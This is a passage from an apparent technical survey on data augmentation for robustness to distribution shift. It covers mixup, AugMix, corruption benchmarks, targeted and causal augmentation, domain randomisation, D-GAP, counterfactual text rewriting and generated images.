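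### mixup

*mixup* (2017) introduced a method that blends pairs of training examples, labels included. For two random examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$, with each label written as a list of class probabilities, the blended example is

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

If $\lambda=0.7$ and the images show a cat and a dog, the new label is 70% cat and 30% dog, and the loss is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$. With $\alpha=1$, every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, almost all values of $\lambda$ lie near 0 or 1, so mixup becomes plain training.

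Mixup assumes that labels change linearly between examples. If the true relation is $y=x^2$, an even blend of the points (0, 0) and (2, 4) gives (1, 2), but the correct value at 1 is 1. Blending can also mislabel classes. If class A lies at 0 and 2 and class B at 1, an even blend of A examples from 0 and 2 lands on class B with the label A. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the plain training loss, but also proves that mixup does minimise this loss under mild conditions on the data, given a sufficiently flexible model.

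With a simpler model, the two objectives can differ even on easy data. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with two equally common inputs, −1 and 1, whose labels are positive in 25% and 75% of cases respectively. Logistic regression with plain training predicts these probabilities exactly. Mixup with $\alpha=1$ pulls the predictions only slightly towards 50%, and solving the equations gives a prediction of about 74.8% at 1.

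### AugMix

Long chains of operations can distort an image beyond recognition. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, addressed this by blending several short chains with the original image. For each image $x$, the procedure is:

1. Build three chains. Each consists of one to three operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterising, with a random strength for each.
2. Apply each chain $c_i$ to the original image.
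3. Draw three positive weights $w_i$ that sum to one from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which makes every such set of weights equally likely.
4. Draw $m$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and blend:

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

5. Repeat the steps with new random draws to get a second altered copy, $x''$.

Only the original image enters the usual loss. A second term, the consistency loss, penalises the network for giving different predictions on the three versions. If $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ are the predicted class probabilities and $\bar p$ is their average, the total loss is

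$$\ell(p,y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big[\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\bar p)+\text{KL}(p'\,\Vert\,\bar p)+\text{KL}(p''\,\Vert\,\bar p)\Big]$$

where $\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\bar p)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/\bar p_c)$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For two classes, predictions of 90%, 60% and 30% for the first class give a bracket divided by three of about 0.14. Identical predictions give zero. The network has to process three images per training example, but the finished model costs no more to run.

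AugMix still depends on the label surviving. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when an alteration swaps its colours.

### ImageNet-C and the gains of 2019

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard set of damaged images for comparing such methods. It contains ImageNet's test images altered by 15 artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions comprise noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Developers are supposed to keep these corruptions out of training.

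Some corruptions are harder than others, so the usual measure divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, the early network. With $E_{c,s}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$,

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios. A model that is wrong on 40% of images where AlexNet is wrong on 80% has a corruption error of 50%. An mCE of 80% means that the model's error rate is on average 80% of AlexNet's, not that the model misclassifies 80% of the images.

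AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, the best result at the time, and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), which shares some authors with the AugMix paper, gives an mCE of 76.7% for a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy. The difference of almost four points is about a third of AugMix's gain, so mCE figures from different papers are hard to compare.

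On CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part of AugMix contributes, using a Wide ResNet.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Crops and mirroring only | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% |
| Blended chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Random variety alone accounts for about 10 of the 16 points. Mixup also helped, but less than AugMix. Average error over four networks was 29.0% with standard training, 23.5% with mixup and 12.5% with AugMix. Combining the two methods was worse than using AugMix alone. Mixup also made the predicted probabilities less accurate on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, as expected if it makes a network less confident everywhere.

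These results are dated, and ImageNet-C may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on web images. But *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant direction in research on corrupted images.

### Gains follow likeness to the test

AugMix leaves out operations that also occur in ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. They trained networks on overlaid copies of altered images and tested them on motion blur. Shifting and rotating helped a great deal, while colour changes did not. Overlaid copies of a slightly shifted image look like a blurred image, so training on them was in effect training on blur.

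To measure likeness, Mintun and colleagues took the features of a trained network and computed the average change $\phi(t)$ that an alteration $t$ causes in them. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is the distance from its *closest* sampled alteration to the corruption's average:

$$d = \min_{t\in A}\;\big\lVert \phi(t) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[\phi(c)] \big\rVert$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations. They use the closest alteration and not the average one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

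They then trained a model with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic augmentation operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the features represent it poorly.

If the gains come from similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions, they should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, while keeping a standard network's average error about the same as on ImageNet-C. The error rates in the table are not divided by AlexNet's. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random part of the image. DeepAugment passes images through an image-processing network whose internal values are randomly distorted.

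| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain over standard training, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 → 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 → 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 → 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 → 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix keeps more than half. Several networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the losses are not simply due to the new corruptions being harder.

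Even the new scores depend on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score within 0.2 points of standard training. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes the related point that when robustness to one corruption correlates with robustness to another, a benchmark with both partly counts the same ability twice.

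The evidence supports variety in augmentation more than it supports any single method. Mintun and colleagues found that adding a few operations similar to the test corruptions lowered error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it. A developer who doesn't know the new domain can therefore include many kinds of change with little increase in error. Mintun and colleagues also recommend splitting the kinds of corruption between validation and test sets, as developers do with images. For example, a developer could tune augmentation strength on blur and noise, then test on warping and glare.

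### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

These corruptions are all artificial. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether robustness to such corruptions carries over to unmodified images from new sources.

A better model usually scores higher on every test set, so a higher score under shift need not indicate special robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy under shift from ordinary accuracy, using models without any robustness method. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it exceeds that prediction:

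$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose standard models that score 76% on ImageNet score 63% on a new test set, and each additional point on ImageNet comes with 1.1 more points on the new set. An augmented model that scores 78% on ImageNet and 65.2% on the new set has improved on both, but its effective robustness is zero because a standard model with 78% on ImageNet would also be expected to score 65.2% on the new set.

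Robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues built to reproduce ImageNet, and so accounted for about 6% of its variation. Many models that were robust to noise and blur had little or no advantage on the new photographs. Training on far more data helped somewhat, but at best reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

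However, ImageNetV2 is a rather unfavourable test of augmentation, because nobody selected its photographs for blur, noise or unusual style. A method that makes a network less sensitive to texture therefore has little to correct. Taori and colleagues also caution that they tested the average over many corruptions, and that particular corruptions might predict particular natural shifts.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* covers other kinds of natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images showing ImageNet objects as paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions, along with 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken. They also trained networks to identify the type of business from pictures of North American shopfronts, then tested them on French ones. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks.

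| Test images | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes | 7.9% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| Naturally blurred photographs | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| Shopfronts, North America | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% | |
| Shopfronts, France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | |

Error on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so higher ordinary accuracy can't explain the 10.7-point gain on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues confirmed the effect using their own framework, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for DeepAugment with AugMix. Augmentation therefore sometimes helps with natural shifts.

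The gains are still much smaller on real blur than on the artificial benchmark. The combined method lowered average error from 65% to 45% on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur, but by only seven points on real blur. Without any special augmentation, a larger network, ResNet-152, did about as well as AugMix on both ImageNet-R and real blur.

Augmentation made almost no difference on the French shopfronts. French buildings and signs differ in design from North American ones, and distorting a picture of an American pharmacy doesn't reproduce those differences. Augmentation also failed to narrow the gap between familiar and altered conditions on photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the garment was visible. AugMix raised the average score under altered conditions from 55.1 to 57.3, but the score under familiar conditions rose slightly more.

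Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over from artificial to natural changes when they look alike, which would explain the conflict between the two studies. They did not test this on natural images, but it fits most of the results. It would also explain why colour augmentation worked so well on Tellez and colleagues' slides, which differed between hospitals mainly in colour.

### The flat-minima account

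Similarity between an augmentation and the change met at test time helps predict where augmentation will work, but it does not explain why training on one change should help with another. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose a general explanation based on the shape of the training loss. When the parameters move a little, the loss hardly changes at a *flat minimum* but rises quickly at a sharp one. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) also links sharp minima to worse results under distribution shift.

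Their argument starts from the fact that a small change $\delta$ to the input can have the same effect as some small change $\Delta$ to the parameters:

$$f(x+\delta;\,\theta) = f(x;\,\theta+\Delta)$$

Changing a model's input can have the same effect as changing its parameters. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 2 turns 10 into 20. Its output rises to 22 if the input changes to 11, or if the input stays at 10 and the factor changes to 2.2. If training makes the loss low everywhere close to each image, it also makes the loss low for parameters close to the final ones, so the minimum is flat. Yoo and Yoon then derive a tighter bound on the loss in a new domain.

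The condition is that the augmentation gives every sufficiently small change a positive probability density. For some radius $\gamma_{\mathcal A}>0$,

$$P_{\mathcal A}(x+\delta \mid x) > 0 \quad\text{for all } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \gamma_{\mathcal A}$$

Few methods satisfy this condition if it is taken literally. A CIFAR image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the condition requires changes in every direction. AugMix varies an image through a handful of random strengths and weights, so it reaches only a small part of the neighbourhood. Yoo and Yoon check how often altered images lie close to the original, which doesn't show that they surround it. The theory also excludes mixup, because mixup changes the labels.

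The bound also includes a term for the difference between the training and new distributions, which augmentation does not reduce. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, that term alone equals 1, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error rate in a very different domain.

Yoo and Yoon compared five augmentation methods. PixMix blends training images with other pictures, and StyleAug changes an image's style with a neural network. On CIFAR, AugMix produced many copies close to the original, RandAugment and PixMix produced some, and DeepAugment and StyleAug produced almost none. On ImageNet, DeepAugment also produced many close copies. PACS and OfficeHome test domain generalisation between kinds of picture, such as photographs and drawings. The first three rows of the table give error, where lower is better, and the last two give accuracy.

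| Test | Plain training | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (error) | 30.5 | 15.2 | 19.7 | 10.6 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C (error) | 59.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 35.1 | 62.3 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| PACS (accuracy) | 79.8 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 64.4 | 83.7 |
| OfficeHome (accuracy) | 68.2 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 44.7 | 64.5 |

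The CIFAR rows broadly support the theory because the three methods that produce nearby copies reduced error and the other two did not. DeepAugment's success on ImageNet-C, where it does produce nearby copies, also supports it. But the gains did not grow with the number of nearby copies. PixMix produced far fewer than AugMix but beat it on both CIFAR tests, and AugMix gained only 0.03 points on ImageNet-C despite producing many.

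Yoo and Yoon write that StyleAug does not improve robustness, yet it has the highest accuracy on PACS, a domain-shift benchmark, at 3.9 points above plain training. A simpler explanation is that StyleAug trains models on changes of style, and PACS tests them on similar changes. DeepAugment, the best of the five methods on ImageNet-C, lost 15.4 points on PACS and 23.5 on OfficeHome, another domain-shift benchmark.

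## Augmentation aimed at a known difference between domains

General-purpose augmentation works best when one of its changes happens to resemble the difference between the training domain and the new one. Developers who know how their domains differ, for instance in staining, can edit the training examples to imitate that difference. The feature they vary then becomes a less reliable clue to the label.

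The hard part is deciding which features to preserve. The augmentation should vary features that differ between domains and are irrelevant to the label, and preserve those that help predict the label in a new domain.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, describe this idea in causal terms. One of their examples is a set of photographs of cows and camels. The country where someone takes a photograph affects both the animal and the landscape, so the landscape predicts the animal although neither causes the other. More generally, a hidden common cause affects the domain $d$ and the label $y$. The domain produces some features $h_d$, such as the colours of the landscape, and the label produces others, $h_y$, such as the animal's shape. Together they make up the image:

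$$x = f(h_d, h_y)$$

An experimenter could break the link by moving cows into a desert and photographing them there. This is an intervention, written $\text{do}(h_d)$, because the experimenter sets the landscape without regard to the animal. Augmentation simulates it with photographs that already exist. The simulation is exact if editing the finished image gives the same result as intervening before taking the picture:

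$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big) = f\big(\text{do}(h_d),\,h_y\big)$$

Turning a red handwritten digit green meets this condition, because the result looks like the same digit written in green ink. Changing the colours of a whole photograph of a camel in the desert does not quite meet it, because the camel changes colour along with the sand.

Developers usually can't check the condition, as Ilse and colleagues acknowledge. An edit may miss some of the domain's features or damage some of the label's features. Their experiment with synthetic data suggests that an imperfect edit can still help. A model trained with strong noise on all five domain features had the same error as a model that used only the label's features. Models trained with noise on at least three of the five had lower error than a model trained without noise, even when the noise also affected some of the label's features.

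They also propose a way to choose among candidate edits:

1. Split the examples from the training domains into a training and a validation set.
2. For each candidate, train a classifier on altered images to predict the *domain*, and measure its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest accuracy, and any others that are statistically indistinguishable from it.

The table compares accuracy after plain training, training with the selected edits, and training with all candidate edits together. In the coloured digits, colour predicts the label in training but mostly predicts the wrong label in the test domain.

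| Test | Plain training | Selected edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

Digits are an easy test of the method, because random rotations and colours reproduce the test domain almost exactly. On PACS, which is a fairer test, the procedure selected changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which raised accuracy on sketches from 54.1% to 72.2%.

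Training with every edit was worse than plain training on two of the three tests. On PACS, random rotation alone caused a large drop, which shows that an edit can do harm even when it leaves every label correct. Horses stand upright in both photographs and sketches, so rotating them removes a clue that works in every domain.

### What outcome-invariant augmentation can identify

*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) shows that a well-chosen edit generally does not reveal the true relation between input and outcome, although the causal account might suggest that it does. The paper studies outcomes of the form $y = f(x) + \text{noise}$, where a hidden cause affects both $x$ and the noise. An edit $g$ is outcome-invariant if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every input $x$. Applying such an edit produces the same data as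 a soft intervention, which changes how the inputs arise without controlling them completely.

A small example shows the limits. Let $u$, $v$ and $c$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$x_1 = u + c, \qquad x_2 = v + c, \qquad y = x_1 + c$$

The hidden cause is $c$. The true effect of $x_1$ on $y$ is 1 and that of $x_2$ is 0, but linear regression on unlimited data estimates 1.33 and 0.33. Adding random noise to $x_2$ is outcome-invariant, since $x_2$ has no effect. With very strong noise, the estimates become 1.5 and 0, so the false effect of $x_2$ disappears but the estimate for $x_1$ gets worse. If an experimenter then set both inputs without regard to $c$, the excess squared error would be 0.5 with the added noise and 0.67 without it. The added noise makes the model more robust, but more data would not remove the remaining error.

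Akbar and colleagues find that an edit reduces this bias if it varies the spurious features. They also propose training on an approximation of an edit's worst case instead of its average, and report that this reduces the bias further. The true effect generally remains unidentified in both cases.

### Features to vary and features to keep

Ilse and colleagues' selection procedure favours edits that hide the domain. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that this can go too far, because some features that differ between domains are useful in all of them. They distinguish four classes of feature, according to whether each is related to the label and to the domain:

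| | Same in every domain | Differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Related to the label** | The animal itself | Habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| **Unrelated to the label** | The direction the animal faces | Details of the site, such as two trees or three |

These relations hold across all possible domains but may not hold in the training data. For example, if only one camera has three trees in view and it mostly films elephants, then three trees predict elephants in training. Habitat, by contrast, does help identify an animal, since wild African elephants, for instance, don't live in Guatemalan forests. It is also useful when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

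General-purpose edits such as mirroring vary only the direction the animal faces. *Domain-invariant* edits vary everything that differs between domains, including habitat. *Targeted* edits vary the details of the site but keep the habitat the same.

Gao and colleagues designed a targeted edit for each of three datasets:

- **Tissue slides (Camelyon17).** The edit varies stain colour and leaves the shapes of cells alone. It uses fixed dye colours $M$ to convert each pixel $x$ into amounts of dye, $S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}$. It then draws a random factor $\alpha$ between $1-s$ and $1+s$ and a random offset $\beta$ between $-s$ and $s$, and converts back with $x' = \exp[-(\alpha S+\beta)M]$. The strength $s$ was between 0.05 and 0.1.
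- **Wildlife photographs (iWildCam).** The training images come from 243 fixed cameras. The edit cuts out the animal along an automatically drawn outline and pastes it onto an empty picture from a random training camera. This camera must have recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat.
- **Bird calls.** The data are 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon and the northeastern United States. The edit pastes a call into a recording without birds from the same region, and varies the colours of the resulting sound image to imitate different microphone settings.

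Models trained on Camelyon17 can easily use stain colour as a shortcut, because the average colours of tumour and healthy patches differ in the training hospitals. Tellez and colleagues had already used colour augmentation on slides and found large gains. Gao and colleagues' main contribution is to explain when such edits work.

### Results on three datasets

The table shows scores in domains absent from training. The scores are accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for the other two. Macro F1 combines missed and false detections into one score per class and averages over the classes, so rare species count as much as common ones.

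| Training | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.2 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Best general-purpose augmentation | 75.3 | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Best method that aims for domain invariance | 73.6 | 30.3 | 29.4 |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5 | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation beat plain training by 25.3, 6.3 and 10.0 points, and the best general-purpose method by 15.2, 3.2 and 6.0 points. Scores in the familiar domains also rose. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation improved effective robustness too, meaning that scores on new cameras rose more than scores on familiar cameras predicted. General-purpose methods gained only about as much on new cameras as predicted.

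To test whether keeping the habitat matters, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from all cameras, and bird calls into recordings from all regions. The scores fell to 34.7 for animals and 33.7 for bird calls, which supports their principle. However, these unselective versions still beat plain training by 4.5 and 5.9 points, so more than half of the gain on both datasets came from varying the background, even without matching the habitat. Choosing animal backgrounds from the same country gave 36.7, nearly the same score as choosing them from cameras that had recorded the species.

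The benefit also depends on the starting model. Gao and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with a large version of CLIP, a pretrained image-text model. Plain training reached 96.0% on Camelyon17, and the stain edit raised this only to 97.1%. On iWildCam, augmentation raised the score from 43.5 to 45.5. The 25-point gain came from a network trained from scratch on data from three hospitals, so developers who start from a strong pretrained model can expect a smaller gain.

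### Why more examples are not enough

Gao and colleagues also analyse a linear model that explains why general-purpose augmentation may fail even with unlimited data. Each domain has attributes that vary between domains with variance $\tau^2$, and examples scatter around them with variance $\sigma^2$. A few attributes affect the outcome, with coefficients $\beta$, while the rest are irrelevant. Let $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$, let $p$ be the number of domain-dependent features and $D$ the number of training domains. With

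$$K = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

the expected excess error in new domains, compared with the best possible linear model, is as follows.

| Training | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Plain or general-purpose | at least $K(1-D/p)$, if $D<p$ |
| Domain-invariant | exactly $K$ |
| Targeted | falls towards zero about as fast as $(\log D)/D$, once $D$ is large enough |

Suppose there are 5 useful and 500 irrelevant features, $\gamma^2=10$ and 200 training domains. The formulas give an excess error of at least $0.60K$ for plain training, $K$ for domain-invariant augmentation and at most about $0.06K$ for targeted augmentation. When there are fewer domains than features, irrelevant features correlate with useful ones by chance, and more examples from the same domains don't remove the correlation. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 irrelevant features, so the training domains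 need to cover only the 5 useful ones.

In simulations with 100,000 examples, general-purpose augmentation did not improve on plain training. With 5,000 examples it helped, because it stopped the model from memorising examples. Domain-invariant augmentation beat both general-purpose augmentation and plain training when there were few examples and few domains.

The analysis assumes that the developer knows exactly which features are irrelevant and that new domains come from the same population as the training domains. A camera in a zoo would violate the second assumption, because habitat does not indicate species there.

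### Domain randomisation in simulators

Robotics researchers often train models in simulators, where they can produce labelled images cheaply and know the position of every object. The new domain is the real world, which differs from the simulator in lighting, surfaces and camera properties. Domain randomisation varies these simulator settings, $\xi$, and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{sim}(\xi)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

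Tobin, Fong and colleagues introduced the term "domain randomization" in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them.

The simulator makes the causal condition easy to meet, because the developer changes the surface before rendering the image and keeps the object's position the same. But randomisation covers only properties that the simulator represents. If real cameras blur moving objects and the simulated camera never does, varying the textures does not prepare the network for blur.

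### D-GAP: edits without knowledge of the dataset

Outlines of animals and dye colours take expert knowledge to obtain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, propose an automatic alternative. It uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitudes mostly reflect style, and phases mostly reflect shapes. For a training image $x_1$ with label $y_1$ and an image $x_2$ from another domain, the procedure is:

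1. Compute the amplitudes $A_1$ and $A_2$ of both images.
2. Measure how strongly the loss on $x_1$ responds to each of its amplitudes, $G = |\partial \ell/\partial A_1|$.
3. Turn $G$ into mixing weights $w$ between 0 and 1, with larger weights where the loss responds more, and blend within a central range of frequencies: $A' = (1-w)A_1 + wA_2$.
4. Combine $A'$ with the phases of $x_1$, then blend the result with a pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two images to restore detail. Keep the label $y_1$.

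The idea is that a model relies too heavily on amplitudes typical of its training domains, so the procedure changes those amplitudes most.

D-GAP scores higher than Gao and colleagues' targeted edits, but its networks also had better starting points. For Camelyon17, Wang and colleagues used a pretrained network and trained a classifier on its fixed features before fine-tuning the whole network. The table therefore includes each approach's score without augmentation.

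| Dataset | Gao and colleagues, plain → targeted | Wang and colleagues, no augmentation → D-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 65.2 → 90.5 | 91.4 → 96.4 |
| iWildCam | 30.2 → 36.5 | 31.2 → 36.8 |
| Bird calls | 27.8 → 37.8 | 30.1 → 40.7 |

On Camelyon17, the larger network without augmentation already beat Gao and colleagues' best result with the smaller network. On the other two datasets, both approaches produce similar gains. D-GAP mixes in images from other cameras without regard to habitat and still matches the targeted edit on iWildCam, so keeping the habitat may matter less than Gao and colleagues' analysis suggests.

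D-GAP's largest gain is on Galaxy10, where a model classifies galaxies by shape. Accuracy on images from a second telescope survey rose from 54.3% to 83.4%. The training images all came from one survey, so Wang and colleagues mixed in unlabelled images from the test set. Developers can do the same if they can collect unlabelled images from the new domain, but the result does not apply to a domain they can't observe.

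The evidence for setting the mixing weights from the loss is weaker than the evidence for mixing amplitudes. A fixed map that favoured low frequencies scored 96.1 on Camelyon17, 36.0 on iWildCam, 38.4 on bird calls and 80.5 on Galaxy10. Weights set from the loss added between 0.3 and 2.9 points to these scores, but each training step took about 3.7 times as long as in plain training. Mixing only pixels reduced accuracy on Camelyon17 to 69.8%.

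### Counterfactual rewriting of text

Text has no equivalent of a dye or a background that software can easily replace. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton instead paid people to rewrite texts so that the *label* changed. A worker given a negative film review made it positive with as few edits as possible, so "a dull horror film" might become "a gripping horror film".

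This reverses the usual approach, because the edit changes $h_y$ and the label while keeping everything else. Let $z$ be the unedited part of a review. If every review has a rewritten counterpart with the opposite label and the same $z$, then

$$p(y=\text{positive}\mid z) = \tfrac12$$

Even if most horror films in the original data have bad reviews, the word "horror" no longer predicts the label in the combined data. Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on only the original reviews or only the rewritten ones did badly on the other set, while classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

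The method depends on which words people edit. If workers change adjectives but leave a subtler sign of disappointment in place, that sign appears under both labels and looks irrelevant. If they often create negative reviews by adding "not", the word becomes a new shortcut. Joshi and He reported both kinds of problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). The edited features were robust, but training on them could keep a model from learning other robust features, and the edits could strengthen existing spurious correlations. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on rewritten sentence pairs for a reasoning task generalised no better than models trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs.

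Language models make rewriting much cheaper. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a large language model to propose edits and a second model to discard those without the intended label. The filter is important because a fluent rewrite may leave the label unchanged, but it can also introduce bias by keeping only edits that the second model already classifies as intended. A language model may also overuse certain phrases for each label, which a classifier can learn as easily as it learns "not". Developers can look for such phrases by comparing word frequencies in the two classes, and should have people label a sample of the rewrites without seeing the intended label.

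### Generated images

An image generator can produce combinations that are rare or absent in the training data, such as a waterbird in a forest, without needing an outline of the bird. It can also change several properties together in a plausible way, so that a night scene has the right shadows as well as less light.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, use a pretrained text-to-image model when only one training domain is available. They first learn a prompt for each class from the training images. This prompt is a list of numbers in place of a word, so it can represent things that are hard to describe. They then learn prompts for new styles one at a time, starting from a few styles that they chose by hand. Each new style should keep the class recognisable and differ from the styles already stored. If $p_{\text{class}}$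 is the probability of the intended class and $p_i$ that of stored style $i$, the published loss is

$$-\log p_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \log p_i$$

The second term may not work as intended, because the style probabilities sum to one. With two stored styles, the sum of the log probabilities is −1.39 for an image that resembles both equally and −4.62 for one that is 99% like the first. The loss therefore rewards strong resemblance to a single stored style, unless the code differs from the formula. Xu and colleagues still report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

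They also note that it is hard to guarantee that generated domains will be close to the target domain. A generator trained only on one hospital's slides has no information about another hospital's scanner. A generator pretrained on web images adds information about sketches and paintings, because its training data include many of them. But if those data contain nothing like the new scanner's images, the generator can match them only by chance. Generating more images doesn't help, since they all come from the same learned distribution.

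The labels of generated images also need checking, because they come from the prompt and not from inspection of the image. For a tumour classifier, a pathologist would have to confirm that the generated tissue matches the prompt.

### Differences the developer did not foresee

Targeted edits address only the differences that developers choose to vary. On bird calls, a model trained with the targeted edit scored 75.6 on familiar microphones and 37.8 on new ones, so the edit removed only a small part of the gap. To check whether the new recordings were simply harder, Gao and colleagues trained a model on 365 clips from the new microphones. It reached a macro F1 of 51.9 on other clips from those microphones, compared with 23.9 after training on the original data. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between the microphones' recordings that pasting and colour changes do not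 reproduce.

The edit can also introduce a new difference between classes. In the wildlife experiment, pictures labelled "empty" stayed unaltered, so traces of cutting and pasting appeared only in pictures with animals. A model could learn to treat these traces as a sign of an animal. Pasting patches of empty background into some of the empty pictures would remove this clue.

Before training, developers can ask a subject expert to relabel altered examples. After training, they can compare how models trained with and without the augmentation perform on a domain that the developers did not look at when designing it.

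## Weighting training examples to match a target domain

Weighting changes how much each training example counts but, unlike augmentation, does not change the examples themselves. A training set with the wrong proportions can then stand in for one with the right proportions.

### The importance weight

Let $p$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the target domain, where developers will use the model. Developers want a low expected loss under $q$, but their examples come from $p$. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each example's loss by the density ratio $q/p$. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace its use for covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

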